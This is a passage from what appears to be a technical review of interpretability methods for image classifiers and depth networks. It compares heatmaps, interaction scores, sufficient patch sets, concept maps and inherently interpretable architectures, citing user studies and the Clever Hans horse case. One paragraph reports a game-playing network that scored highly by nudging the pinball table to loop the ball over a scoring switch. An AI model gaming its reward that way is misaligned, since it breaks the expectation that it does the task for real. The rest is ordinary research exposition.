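Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and sampled Shapley values beat the detector on average, but not by much. Casper and colleagues point out that these were ideal conditions, because the researchers already had images with the trigger in them. An engineer looking for an unknown fault may have no such image to map.

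The measure is somewhat harsh. If the network recognises the emoji by its eyes and mouth, a map highlighting only those would be accurate but would correlate poorly with a mask covering the whole patch. The green star works only on wallets, so the network has learned something like an "and" of star and wallet. A good map could reasonably highlight both, but the mask excludes the wallet. These objections make the low correlations weaker evidence against the heatmaps, but they don't explain why so many methods struggled to beat the edge detector, which doesn't use the network and was scored against the same mask.

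### Can people predict the network's output?

Even an accurate heatmap might not help people predict what a network will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured whether people who had seen heatmaps could predict a classifier's output on new images. Each of the 1,150 participants, recruited online, studied five images with the classifier's answers, then guessed its answers for seven new images. They did this three times, with new examples each time. Some participants saw a heatmap with each study image, some saw no map, and a control group saw maps of what stands out to the human eye, which were unrelated to the classifier. Nobody saw a map while guessing, so a map could help only by teaching people a rule they could apply to new images.

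There were three tasks, each with two possible answers:

- Husky or wolf. The classifier had learned to go by the background, such as snow or grass.
- Two plant families, which people without training in botany can't easily tell apart by the shape of the leaves.
- Kit fox or red fox. This was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and half of the images shown were ones it got wrong.

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the three rounds. Guessing at random would give 50%.

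| Map seen while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Control | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Occlusion | 75 | 83 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |

With huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps guessed right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had seen no maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant improvements. The gains on the leaves were smaller, and were statistically significant for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. No method helped with the foxes.

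Colin and colleagues checked whether the fox maps were less accurate than the others. They removed the highest-scoring pixels step by step and measured how far the classifier's score fell, much as Binder and colleagues did with blurring. The fox maps were no worse by this measure. Across the first two tasks, methods that scored better on this measure were, if anything, slightly less useful to people.

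They suggest that the maps failed because a map shows which regions the classifier used but not what about those regions mattered. Knowing that the ears mattered does not help if both kinds of fox have ears and the classifier uses whether they are pointed or round. In support, they found that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task, and that maps were generally less useful when these regions looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three tasks that also differ in other ways, including the classifier and how much people already know about the subject. Each participant also saw only 15 study images, far fewer than an engineer might examine.

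In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied a different use of heatmaps, judging whether a particular prediction is right. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering four kinds of explanation. In one task, people saw a bird photograph with the Grad-CAM map for the network's prediction and said whether they believed the prediction was correct. They accepted 72% of the correct predictions, but also 67% of the wrong ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the figures were 71% and 55%.

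In another task, people saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different label, and had to pick the one for the correct label. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the labels so that people had to rely on the maps. Random choice would give 25%. With the Grad-CAM maps for birds, people picked correctly 71% of the time when the network's prediction was right. When the prediction was wrong, they picked correctly 26% of the time, so the maps gave them practically no help.

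Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four labels the network had chosen. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and picks the label with the highest total, so its choice is the label whose map has the most red. People identified that label for only 50% of the birds that BagNet had classified correctly and 30% of those it had misclassified. The maps for different labels look so similar that people have trouble ranking them by eye.

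Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would give them up only for a model that was at least 6 percentage points more accurate, or 11 points in high-risk uses such as driving. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes Kim and colleagues for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, because such ratings vary greatly from person to person. This is a fair criticism of the confidence ratings, but it doesn't apply to the task of picking one map out of four, which involves no rating.

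The two groups' results are compatible. Colin and colleagues let people see several maps from one classifier and work out a general rule, such as that the classifier relies on snow. Kim and colleagues asked about individual photographs, many of bird species that differ in small details, where knowing which part of the image matters helps less.

### The horse classifier

The best argument for heatmaps is that they exposed a fault nobody had found without them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small pieces of an image statistically. Both recognised horses very well.

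The maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) had extended the method to Fisher vectors. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while some of the Fisher-vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, where a small line of text named its source.

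About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs often carried a copyright mark, and neither the organisers nor the participants of the PASCAL VOC competition noticed this for many years. The problem could not show up in test scores because the test photographs had the same tags.

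Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the idea by cutting the tag out of horse photographs. The Fisher-vector classifier became much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector classifier's classification changed from "car" to "horse".

The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1911 that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been reading cues in the questioner's posture, which Pfungst, too, established by removing the suspected cue.

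In one case from the same study, heatmaps revealed only part of a network's strategy. The network had learned to play a pinball video game and achieved very high scores, and its heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to watch the games to find out that it instead nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely.

People can also overlook a fault that is visible in the maps. The network in the horse study partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that software had added at the edges of the picture to make it square. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only with a program that groups similar maps. They confirmed it by changing the padding and watching the output change. On the horse photographs, the same program separated maps that highlighted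 the horse and rider, the hurdles, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures.

Location was enough in the horse case because the corner contained nothing of interest except the tag, so a map that highlighted the corner made it obvious which feature the classifier had used. How the classifier combined the tag with the rest of the picture didn't matter, since a horse classifier should not use the tag at all. The husky and wolf task is similar, because the snow is separate from the animal and a sound classifier would ignore it. With the foxes, the classifier has to look at the animal to get the answer right, so a map that highlights the ears is as consistent with a good rule as with a bad one.

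## Can a richer heatmap, or a network built to suit one, show how pixels are combined?

An ordinary heatmap gives each pixel one number, which isn't enough to show how the network combines the pixels. Some researchers have added to the map by scoring pairs of inputs, listing the sets of patches that are enough for a prediction, or drawing a separate map for each internal feature. Others have changed the network so that it combines pixels in a way simple enough for one map to show.

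### Scoring pairs of inputs

One extra number is enough to tell the sum, "and" and "or" networks apart. For two inputs, the Shapley interaction index is

I₁₂ = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This index compares the combined effect of the ear and the tail with their separate effects. It equals 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum, 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 for the "and", and 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2 for the "or". A positive index means that the two parts contribute more together than separately, and a negative index means that they duplicate or counteract each other. For the larger family of functions with the parameter c, the index equals −2c, so it determines c, which the single-input scores do not.

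With more inputs, the formula repeats the comparison for every set S of other visible inputs and averages the results, giving each size of S equal weight:

Iᵢⱼ = average over S of [f(S, i and j) − f(S and i) − f(S and j) + f(S)]

*MultiSHAP* (2025) applies this index to networks that take both images and text, where each pair consists of an image patch and a word. Its version halves the scores, which changes their scale but not their sign.

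Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid going through all these sets by applying integrated gradients twice. The ear's score is itself a function of the ear and the tail, so the same method can measure how much the tail contributes to it. They call the result Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

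The second derivative measures how much the slope for one input changes as the other input changes. For the "and", this derivative is 2 everywhere, and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so the interaction score for the ear and the tail is 2 × ¼ = ½. Subtracting this from the ear's integrated-gradients score leaves what Janizek and colleagues call the ear's main effect.

| | Sum | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
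| Integrated gradients, each input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Integrated Hessians, interaction | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Integrated Hessians, main effect of each input | 1 | ½ | 1½ |

Both methods distinguish the three networks, but the main effects are easy to misread. In the "and" network, the ear has a main effect of ½ even though showing the ear alone does not raise the output.

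A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and would show no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, which does not require retraining.

The main obstacle for images is the number of pairs. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs. Cutting it into 196 patches reduces this to 19,110 pairs, but treats each patch as a single unit. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours to score all pairs of 500 inputs for 1,000 examples, on a network with only five layers. Integrated Hessians scaled better because graphics processors can compute the second derivatives in parallel.

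Recent work still uses few inputs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) estimates pairwise scores for CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Each example has about 60 to 72 inputs, image patches and words combined, and the estimates use 1,000 to 100,000 runs of the network.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) works with individual pixels by searching one region of the image at a time. A separate program first divides the photograph into these regions. In each region, the method starts from the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score and adds pixels whose second derivative with it exceeds a threshold. This produces five groups of interacting pixels, which the method scores and merges into one heatmap. The merged map may highlight better pixels, but it no longer records the strength of each interaction. The method also scores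 groups by absolute values, which discards the sign that separates "and" from "or". With a positive threshold, it would not detect the "or" pair at all, because the second derivative there is −2.

Even a complete set of pair scores may not determine how a network combines its inputs. The product 2x₁x₂ and twice the smaller input, 2 min(x₁, x₂), both have a Shapley interaction index of 2 at (1, 1), but they differ when both inputs are only partly present. Pair scores can also fail to show whether a network needs three parts at once. If one network computes f(x) = x₁x₂x₃ and another adds ½ for each pair of visible parts, every pair gets a score of ½ in both. When only two parts are visible, however, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs ½. Scores for groups of three would distinguish them, but 196 patches have 1.24 million such groups.

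Pair scores are also hard to draw. Showing how each of 196 patches interacts with the others takes 196 heatmaps for a single prediction.

### Sets of patches that are enough

Another approach is to look for small parts of an image that are enough for the prediction. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and covers all but a few of the 49 patches. A set of visible patches is sufficient if the network's confidence in its original label is at least 90% of its confidence for the full photograph. The paper looks for minimal sets, which stop being sufficient when any patch is removed.

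The 49 patches can be combined in about 563 trillion ways, so the method uses a beam search. It starts from the patches that an ordinary heatmap scores highest, adds one patch at a time and keeps only the best few combinations at each step. For about 80% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, the search found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, which is at most about a fifth of the picture. Ten patches chosen with Grad-CAM were enough for only about 50%.

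In the ear-and-tail example, the "or" network has two sufficient sets, the ear alone and the tail alone. The sum and the "and" each have one, the ear and tail together. To tell those two networks apart, we need to remove a patch from the set, which halves the sum's output and reduces the output of the "and" to zero.

Shitole and colleagues show this information in a structured attention graph. The graph has up to three sufficient sets at the top. Below each set, it shows the versions with one patch removed, then those with two removed, with the network's confidence next to each picture. A branch stops once the confidence falls below 40%.

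In a test of the graphs, 60 engineering students each saw ten photographs and had to say, for each one, which of two partly covered versions would get the higher confidence from the network. Students who had the graphs answered 86% correctly on average, compared with 53% for Grad-CAM and 54% for I-GOS, another heatmap method. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), people without any explanation got 57% right, so the heatmaps gave no measurable help.

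The task suited the graphs, since the questions were about what happens when patches are covered and the graphs show that for similar cases. The photographs also had several sufficient sets, and it is not clear how common such photographs are. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sets per photograph when sets are not allowed to share patches, but also that 79% of photographs have only one, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Still, the students had to answer questions about combinations they had not seen, and heatmaps of the same photographs did not enable them to do so.

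The sets can also show how families of networks differ. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran the search for 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For each sufficient set, they removed patches one by one and counted the smaller sets that still produced at least half the original confidence.

They call a network compositional if it builds its prediction from many parts jointly and loses confidence gradually as parts disappear. They call it disjunctive if any one of several small sets of parts is enough for the prediction. A compositional network behaves more like the sum than the "and", because a strict "and" would lose all its confidence as soon as one part was missing.

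| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-D (convolutional, newer training) | 9.9 | 6.0 | 332 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, partly modelled on transformers) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
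| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Most convolutional networks were disjunctive and the ordinary transformers compositional, but attention was not the main cause of the difference. Jiang and colleagues retrained simplified versions of ConvNeXt and Swin with batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. Both methods rescale activations between layers, but layer normalisation rescales many feature maps together, while batch normalisation rescales each one separately. The change reduced the number of smaller sets from 3,090 to 673 for ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 for Swin. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation allows a few strong features to dominate the prediction.

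Counting smaller sets has a built-in bias, because a set of eight patches has 254 smaller sets and a set of six has 62. This could explain some of the gap between transformers and convolutional networks. It can't easily explain the ConvNeXt result, since both versions had 9.3 sufficient sets per image and about 6.5 patches per set. Jiang and colleagues caution that these are averages over thousands of photographs, and that any of the networks may behave either way on a given photograph.

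Sufficient sets therefore show more than a heatmap does about how patches combine, but like a heatmap, they don't show what the network found in those patches. The grid is also coarse, and the method shares occlusion's problem of relying on unnatural images.

### A separate map for each internal feature

Concept relevance propagation is aimed at the question of what the network found. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse classifier's use of a source tag. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, it passes back to its input i the share

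Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what input i added to unit j's weighted sum and zⱼ is the whole sum. The ordinary heatmap adds up everything that arrives at each pixel.

The new method chooses one feature map in some layer, sets the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero, and continues backwards. The resulting heatmap shows only the relevance that passed through the chosen feature, and its pixel values add up to that feature's contribution. If "fur" accounts for 6 of the 10 points in a "dog" score, the fur map adds up to 6. To help identify what the feature represents, the software picks the photographs in which the feature contributed most to a prediction and shows their relevant parts. A person names the feature after looking at them.

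For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map mainly highlighted the head. The separate maps showed features that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head, "dots" on the body, and "elongated dots and stripes" on the wings. The ordinary map did not make clear that the dotted texture contributed most to the prediction.

The maps can also show that a network uses related features in opposite ways. One network had feature maps for round buttons and for rectangular keyboard keys, and both became active on photographs of remote controls and laptops. Round buttons counted for "remote control" and keyboard keys counted against it, while nearly the reverse was true for "laptop".

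In another case, a network labelled a photograph "safe", and the heatmap highlighted a band containing a watermark. The separate maps showed that this came from features that responded to white strokes in written characters. One of these features also contributed to the labels "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs had similar watermarks. But it also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so removing it altogether might harm other predictions.

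Achtibat and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people. They used two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image. Each group of 25 people, recruited online, saw explanations from one of five methods and judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89% | 73% |
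| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

The people who saw integrated gradients were the most confident in their answers, though they did little better than guessing. People rated concept relevance propagation the least clear, perhaps because there was more to take in. Participants had to judge whether a network had used a particular feature, which the separate maps are designed to show. The task did not test whether they could tell how the network combined that feature with others.

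Achtibat and colleagues also trace which features in one layer contributed to a feature in the next. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a feature they named "animal on branch" drew on features for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. This is a step towards circuits, a later part of this subject. But the contributions are again shares of a total, so they do not show whether the feature responds only to wood and feathers together or to either alone. Finding out requires switching features off. Achtibat and colleagues did this in the watermark case with the 20 most relevant features in the watermark's region, and found that those features helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive.

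The names are another weakness because they depend on a person's impression of a few pictures, and a single feature map may respond to several different things. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a group of feature maps may represent one concept together.

### Building networks that are easier to explain

All of these methods try to explain a network after training. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should instead build models whose reasoning they can follow. One of her arguments is that an explanation that agreed with the network in every case would amount to the same model, making the network unnecessary. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its users do not know which.

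She also rejects the common assumption that understandable models are less accurate. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. In her best-known example, a short list of rules using age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used by US courts. Her argument is strongest for tables where each column already means something. Single pixels have no such meaning, so a simple rule for images has to work with learned features.

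Achtibat and colleagues object that such models need special architectures, data or training, and that the approach does not help explain the many ordinary networks already in use. How much this matters depends on how much accuracy the simpler networks lose and how much of their calculation people can understand.

#### BagNets

BagNets have the simplest rule. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified the convolutional network ResNet-50 so that each of its final features can depend only on a small square of the image. From each square p, the network computes an amount of evidence e for each label. The score of a label is the average:

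score("dog") = average over p of e("dog", p)

A heatmap of these amounts therefore shows exactly how the network combines its patches, without the need to choose a baseline or an attribution method.

Brendel and Bethge measured how often the correct ImageNet label was among a network's five highest-scoring labels. BagNets using squares of 17 by 17 pixels reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, they reached 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16. BagNets processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, the network they were based on.

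The maps revealed several odd strategies. The network recognised the tench, a fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for photographs. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber slices looked like apples.

Brendel and Bethge also found signs that ordinary classifiers work in a similar way. They covered patches of a photograph one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect when the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, the sum was close to the joint effect for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, though deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. When they scrambled photographs in a way that kept local textures but destroyed overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. An additive map may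 therefore lose less on ImageNet than the ear-and-tail example suggests.

A BagNet's map still does not show how the deep network combines the 1,089 pixels in each 33-by-33-pixel square to produce that square's evidence. Kim and colleagues' experiment with bird photographs showed that people also have trouble adding up the colours.

#### B-cos networks

B-cos networks keep many layers and allow distant parts of an image to interact. They change what each unit computes. A B-cos unit scales the usual weighted sum by how closely the pattern of the inputs matches the pattern of the weights:

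output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × ŵ·x

Here ŵ is the weight vector w scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) is 1 if the input and weights have exactly the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. For an input of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, an ordinary unit with weights ŵ outputs 0.5, while a B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 0.25. A B-cos unit can respond strongly only if its weights resemble the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images. *B-cos Networks* (2022) confirmed on CIFAR-10 photographs that a higher B increases this resemblance.

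For any one image, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum,

y(x) = W(x)x

where the weights W(x) depend on the image. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, point out that this summary is complete, because B-cos networks have no bias terms that would be left over. The weights can be displayed as a colour picture, which often looks like the part of the object that the network used.

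The original B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch. Arya and colleagues instead convert existing networks and train them a little further. They report that the converted networks are often more accurate than both the ordinary versions and B-cos networks trained from scratch. A converted ResNet-18 classified 71.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Compared with training from scratch, conversion reached the same accuracy 4.7 times faster for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and 9 times faster for a small vision transformer. These results support Rudin's claim that a network can be easier to explain without being less accurate.

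But the weighted sum is exact for only one image. The "and" function can be written as x₂ × x₁ + x₁ × x₂, with weights (x₂, x₁), and the "or" function as (2 − x₂) × x₁ + (2 − x₁) × x₂, with weights (2 − x₂, 2 − x₁). At (1, 1), both have weights (1, 1), the same as the plain sum, so all three summaries are exact and identical. The functions differ in how their weights change when the tail disappears, which the summary of one photograph doesn't show.

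#### Prototype networks

Prototype networks compare parts of an image with parts of training images. The original version, ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped develop, learns a set of prototypes during training, each matched to a patch of a real photograph. For a new image, it finds the patch most similar to each prototype and adds up the similarities:

score = Σₖ weight of prototype k × its highest similarity to any patch

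Besides a location, the explanation can then show that a bird's head resembles the head of a particular bird in the training set, and how much this resemblance added to the score.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) compares networks on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and lists an accuracy of 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 85.5% for a later version, ProtoPool. Purity, scored from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a prototype picks out the same part of a bird. It was 0.44 for ProtoPNet but 0.35 for the more accurate ProtoPool. ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, reached 82.2% accuracy with a purity of only 0.13. One prototype in the paper's own network responded to both heads and wings. Splitting ten such prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

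Brendel and Bethge raise a more basic objection. The network measures similarity between lists of internal numbers, and two patches with similar numbers need not look alike to a person. *OPAL* (2026) criticises ProtoPNet for needing several training stages and extra terms to keep the prototypes aligned with real patches, and proposes a single-stage version.

### Relations between distant parts

BagNets and prototype networks both end in a sum, and this limits what they can compute. Brendel and Bethge give the example of an image of only five unconnected bicycle wheels. A BagNet would compute more evidence for "bike" from this image than from a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the sum doesn't take into account whether there is a frame between the wheels.

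The limit remains even if the network knows where each patch is. Suppose two distant patches can each be red or blue, and the network should give a high score when their colours match. An additive network scores the left patch with some function a and the right patch with some function b. But whatever the functions are,

[a(red) + b(red)] + [a(blue) + b(blue)] = [a(red) + b(blue)] + [a(blue) + b(red)]

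The two matching pairs have the same total score as the two mismatched pairs, so the network cannot score both matches above both mismatches. Finding the same point of a scene in two photographs is one such matching task.

A sum can express some relations between patches. If each patch supplies its height in the picture, subtracting one patch's height from another's gives the difference. Brendel and Bethge accept that ImageNet requires little more than local features, and call for tasks that local features can't solve. They suggest using BagNets to measure how well a network can do a task from small patches alone.

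One way around the limit is to let the patches exchange information before the network adds them up. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a vision transformer for medical images, bases its prediction only on the final numbers for each patch. But attention has already mixed the patches, so those numbers may contain information from anywhere in the image, and a high score for a patch no longer means that the evidence was there. Brendel and Bethge suggest keeping the patches separate and adding a second network on top to handle the relations between them. The evidence could then still be traced to each patch, but the relations would be inside the second network, which would need its own explanation.

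## How do networks judge depth from a single image, and what did heatmaps miss?

In monocular depth estimation, a network takes one photograph and estimates a distance for every pixel. The estimate depends on relations between parts of the picture, such as how far below the horizon a car's wheels touch the road. In 2019, two research groups studied which relations these networks use. One group's heatmaps suggested that networks use object size. The other group changed the size of objects in photographs and found that the estimated distance stayed the same.

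### Cues to distance

A single photograph does not determine distances, because many different scenes can produce the same image, as *Any to Full* (2026) points out. If someone built a street at half size and photographed it from half the height, the picture would match one of the real street, although everything in it was half as far away. Networks can still estimate depth because photographs of real scenes contain depth cues, which are properties of an image that indicate distance. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, list eight cues from research on human vision:

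- Position: objects on the ground appear higher in the picture, and closer to the horizon, the farther away they are.
- Apparent size: distant objects look smaller.
- Occlusion: near objects hide parts of those behind them, which gives their order but not their distance.
- Texture: a surface looks finer-grained farther away.
- Perspective: parallel lines converge with distance.
- Shading: brightness indicates how a surface curves.
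- Blur: objects in front of or behind the plane of focus are unsharp.
- Haze: objects kilometres away lose contrast and turn bluish.

Van Dijk and de Croon studied networks trained on KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a moving car. In these scenes, they expected only position and apparent size to matter for judging the distance to other cars. The images are too coarse for texture and blur to help, the distances are too short for haze, and the remaining cues are of little use for estimating an obstacle's distance.

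### Two rules for a car's distance

Suppose a camera is 1.65 m above a flat road, and a car 1.5 m high stands 20 m ahead. The camera's focal length f, which determines how large things appear in the image, is 720 pixels. The car is then 720 × 1.5 / 20 = 54 pixels tall in the picture, and its lower edge is 720 × 1.65 / 20 = 59.4 pixels below the horizon. A network could work back to the distance Z from either number:

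size rule: Z = fH / h = 720 × 1.5 / 54 = 20 m

position rule: Z = fY / y = 720 × 1.65 / 59.4 = 20 m

Here H is the car's real height, h is its height in the picture, Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is how far the car's lower edge lies below the horizon. To use the size rule, the network has to recognise the object and have learned the typical size of such objects. The position rule works for any object that stands on the road, but it requires a flat road and a known camera height and angle.

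The two rules respond differently when the camera tilts. A tilt of 2° moves the whole picture up or down by about 720 × tan 2° = 25 pixels. The car's upper and lower edges move together, so h stays practically the same and the size rule still gives 20 m. But the position rule goes wrong if the network assumes the horizon hasn't moved. An upward tilt puts the car's lower edge 84.5 pixels below the assumed horizon and lowers the estimate to 14 m, while a downward tilt puts the edge only 34.3 pixels below it and raises the estimate to 35 m. A network that locates the horizon in each picture would avoid this error.

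On ordinary photographs from a fixed camera, both rules give the same distance, so a network's accuracy doesn't show which one it uses. A heatmap doesn't easily show this either. Both rules use the car's lower edge, and moving that edge down by one pixel reduces the estimate by similar amounts, 0.36 m under the size rule and 0.33 m under the position rule. Only the size rule uses the upper edge to calculate distance, but a network that uses the position rule must still work out which pixels belong to the car so that it can assign the distance to all of them. The upper edge could therefore be bright in the heatmap whichever rule the network uses.

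### A heatmap for each output pixel

An attribution method explains one number, but a depth network outputs thousands. Hu, Zhang and Okatani argue in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) that this rules out gradient methods and Grad-CAM. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) agrees, arguing that one set of highlighted pixels can't reasonably account for the depths of all pixels.

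This is a good objection to using one heatmap for the whole depth map, but it doesn't rule out gradients. The depth at each output pixel is a single number with a derivative with respect to every input pixel, so each output pixel has its own heatmap. The practical problem is the number of heatmaps. The network used in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (Hu and Okatani, 2019) takes images of 304 by 228 pixels and outputs depth maps of 152 by 114. A full set of heatmaps for one photograph would contain 17,328 maps with 69,312 scores each, or about 1.2 billion numbers.

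Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Latent Transformer for Interpretable Monocular Height Estimation*, reduced this to a single map by choosing one region of the output. Their networks estimate the height of buildings and trees from aerial photographs, a task closely related to depth estimation. They add up the outputs in a small window,

D(x) = sum of the estimated heights in the window

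and compute integrated gradients for D, with a black image as the baseline and 100 steps along the path. Since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, the result is the sum of the heatmaps for all output pixels in the window.

One test used copies of the same building placed in different parts of an image. The network estimated the heights of two equal-sized copies as 10.8 m and 6.9 m, although the true height was 7.2 m. The heatmap for the second copy highlighted much more of the surrounding buildings than the first did. This suggests that the network used the surroundings, but doesn't show how it used them. It may have compared the building with its neighbours, or recognised a type of district where buildings are usually low. Changing the neighbours one at a time would help distinguish between these explanations.

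Adding up outputs can also hide effects. If brightening an input pixel raises the estimate in one half of the window and lowers it equally in the other, the two effects cancel and the pixel's gradient is zero. To study how the halves differ, one could instead compute a heatmap of their difference, or similarly of a car's depth minus the depth of the road beside it. The difference is a more relevant number to explain, but the heatmap still doesn't show how the network computed it.

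### Which pixels can a depth network do without?

Hu and colleagues took a different approach. They looked for the smallest set of pixels from which a network could still produce nearly the same depth map. If N is the depth network, I is the image and M is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, they minimise

difference between N(I) and N(I × M) + λ × average value of M

The first term keeps the depth map close to the original, and the second penalises keeping pixels, so a larger λ gives a sparser mask. Adjusting the mask directly for each image produced noisy results, so they trained a second network to produce a mask from the image and left the depth network unchanged. They also searched for the pixels whose removal would damage the depth map most, but this gave no useful masks.

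They applied the method to four convolutional networks. For the main accuracy test, they used NYU-v2, a collection of indoor scenes, and converted the masks so that each pixel was either kept or removed. The network's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.555 with all pixels and 0.758 with about 36% of them.

In *Improving Depth Gradient Continuity in Transformers*, Yao, Wu and Zhang (2023) later applied the method to a vision transformer, SegFormer, and compared it with the convolutional network.

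| Pixels kept | Error of the convolutional network | Error of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.555 | 0.502 |
| 75% | 0.617 | 0.538 |
| 36% | 0.758 | 0.623 |

Removing 64% of the pixels increased the convolutional network's error by 37% and the transformer's by 24%. Hu and colleagues are therefore generous in concluding that networks can infer depth from a sparse set of pixels about as accurately as from the whole image. Yao and colleagues found that the two networks' masks highlighted similar regions, though the transformer's followed object boundaries more closely.

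The masks kept many edges, but not always the strongest. In one indoor scene, the mask left out a sharp edge at the bottom of a cabinet and kept a fainter one where the cabinet met the wall. In a street scene, it kept the guard rail and left out the white line on the road. When Hu and colleagues used the output of an edge detector as the mask instead, the depth maps were less accurate. The masks therefore contained more useful information than the edge detector's output, unlike many of the heatmaps in earlier tests.

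The masks also tended to cover the insides of objects, especially small ones. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the networks recognise these objects and use their sizes to infer distance. They add that the penalty on large masks may partly explain why this happened more with small objects.

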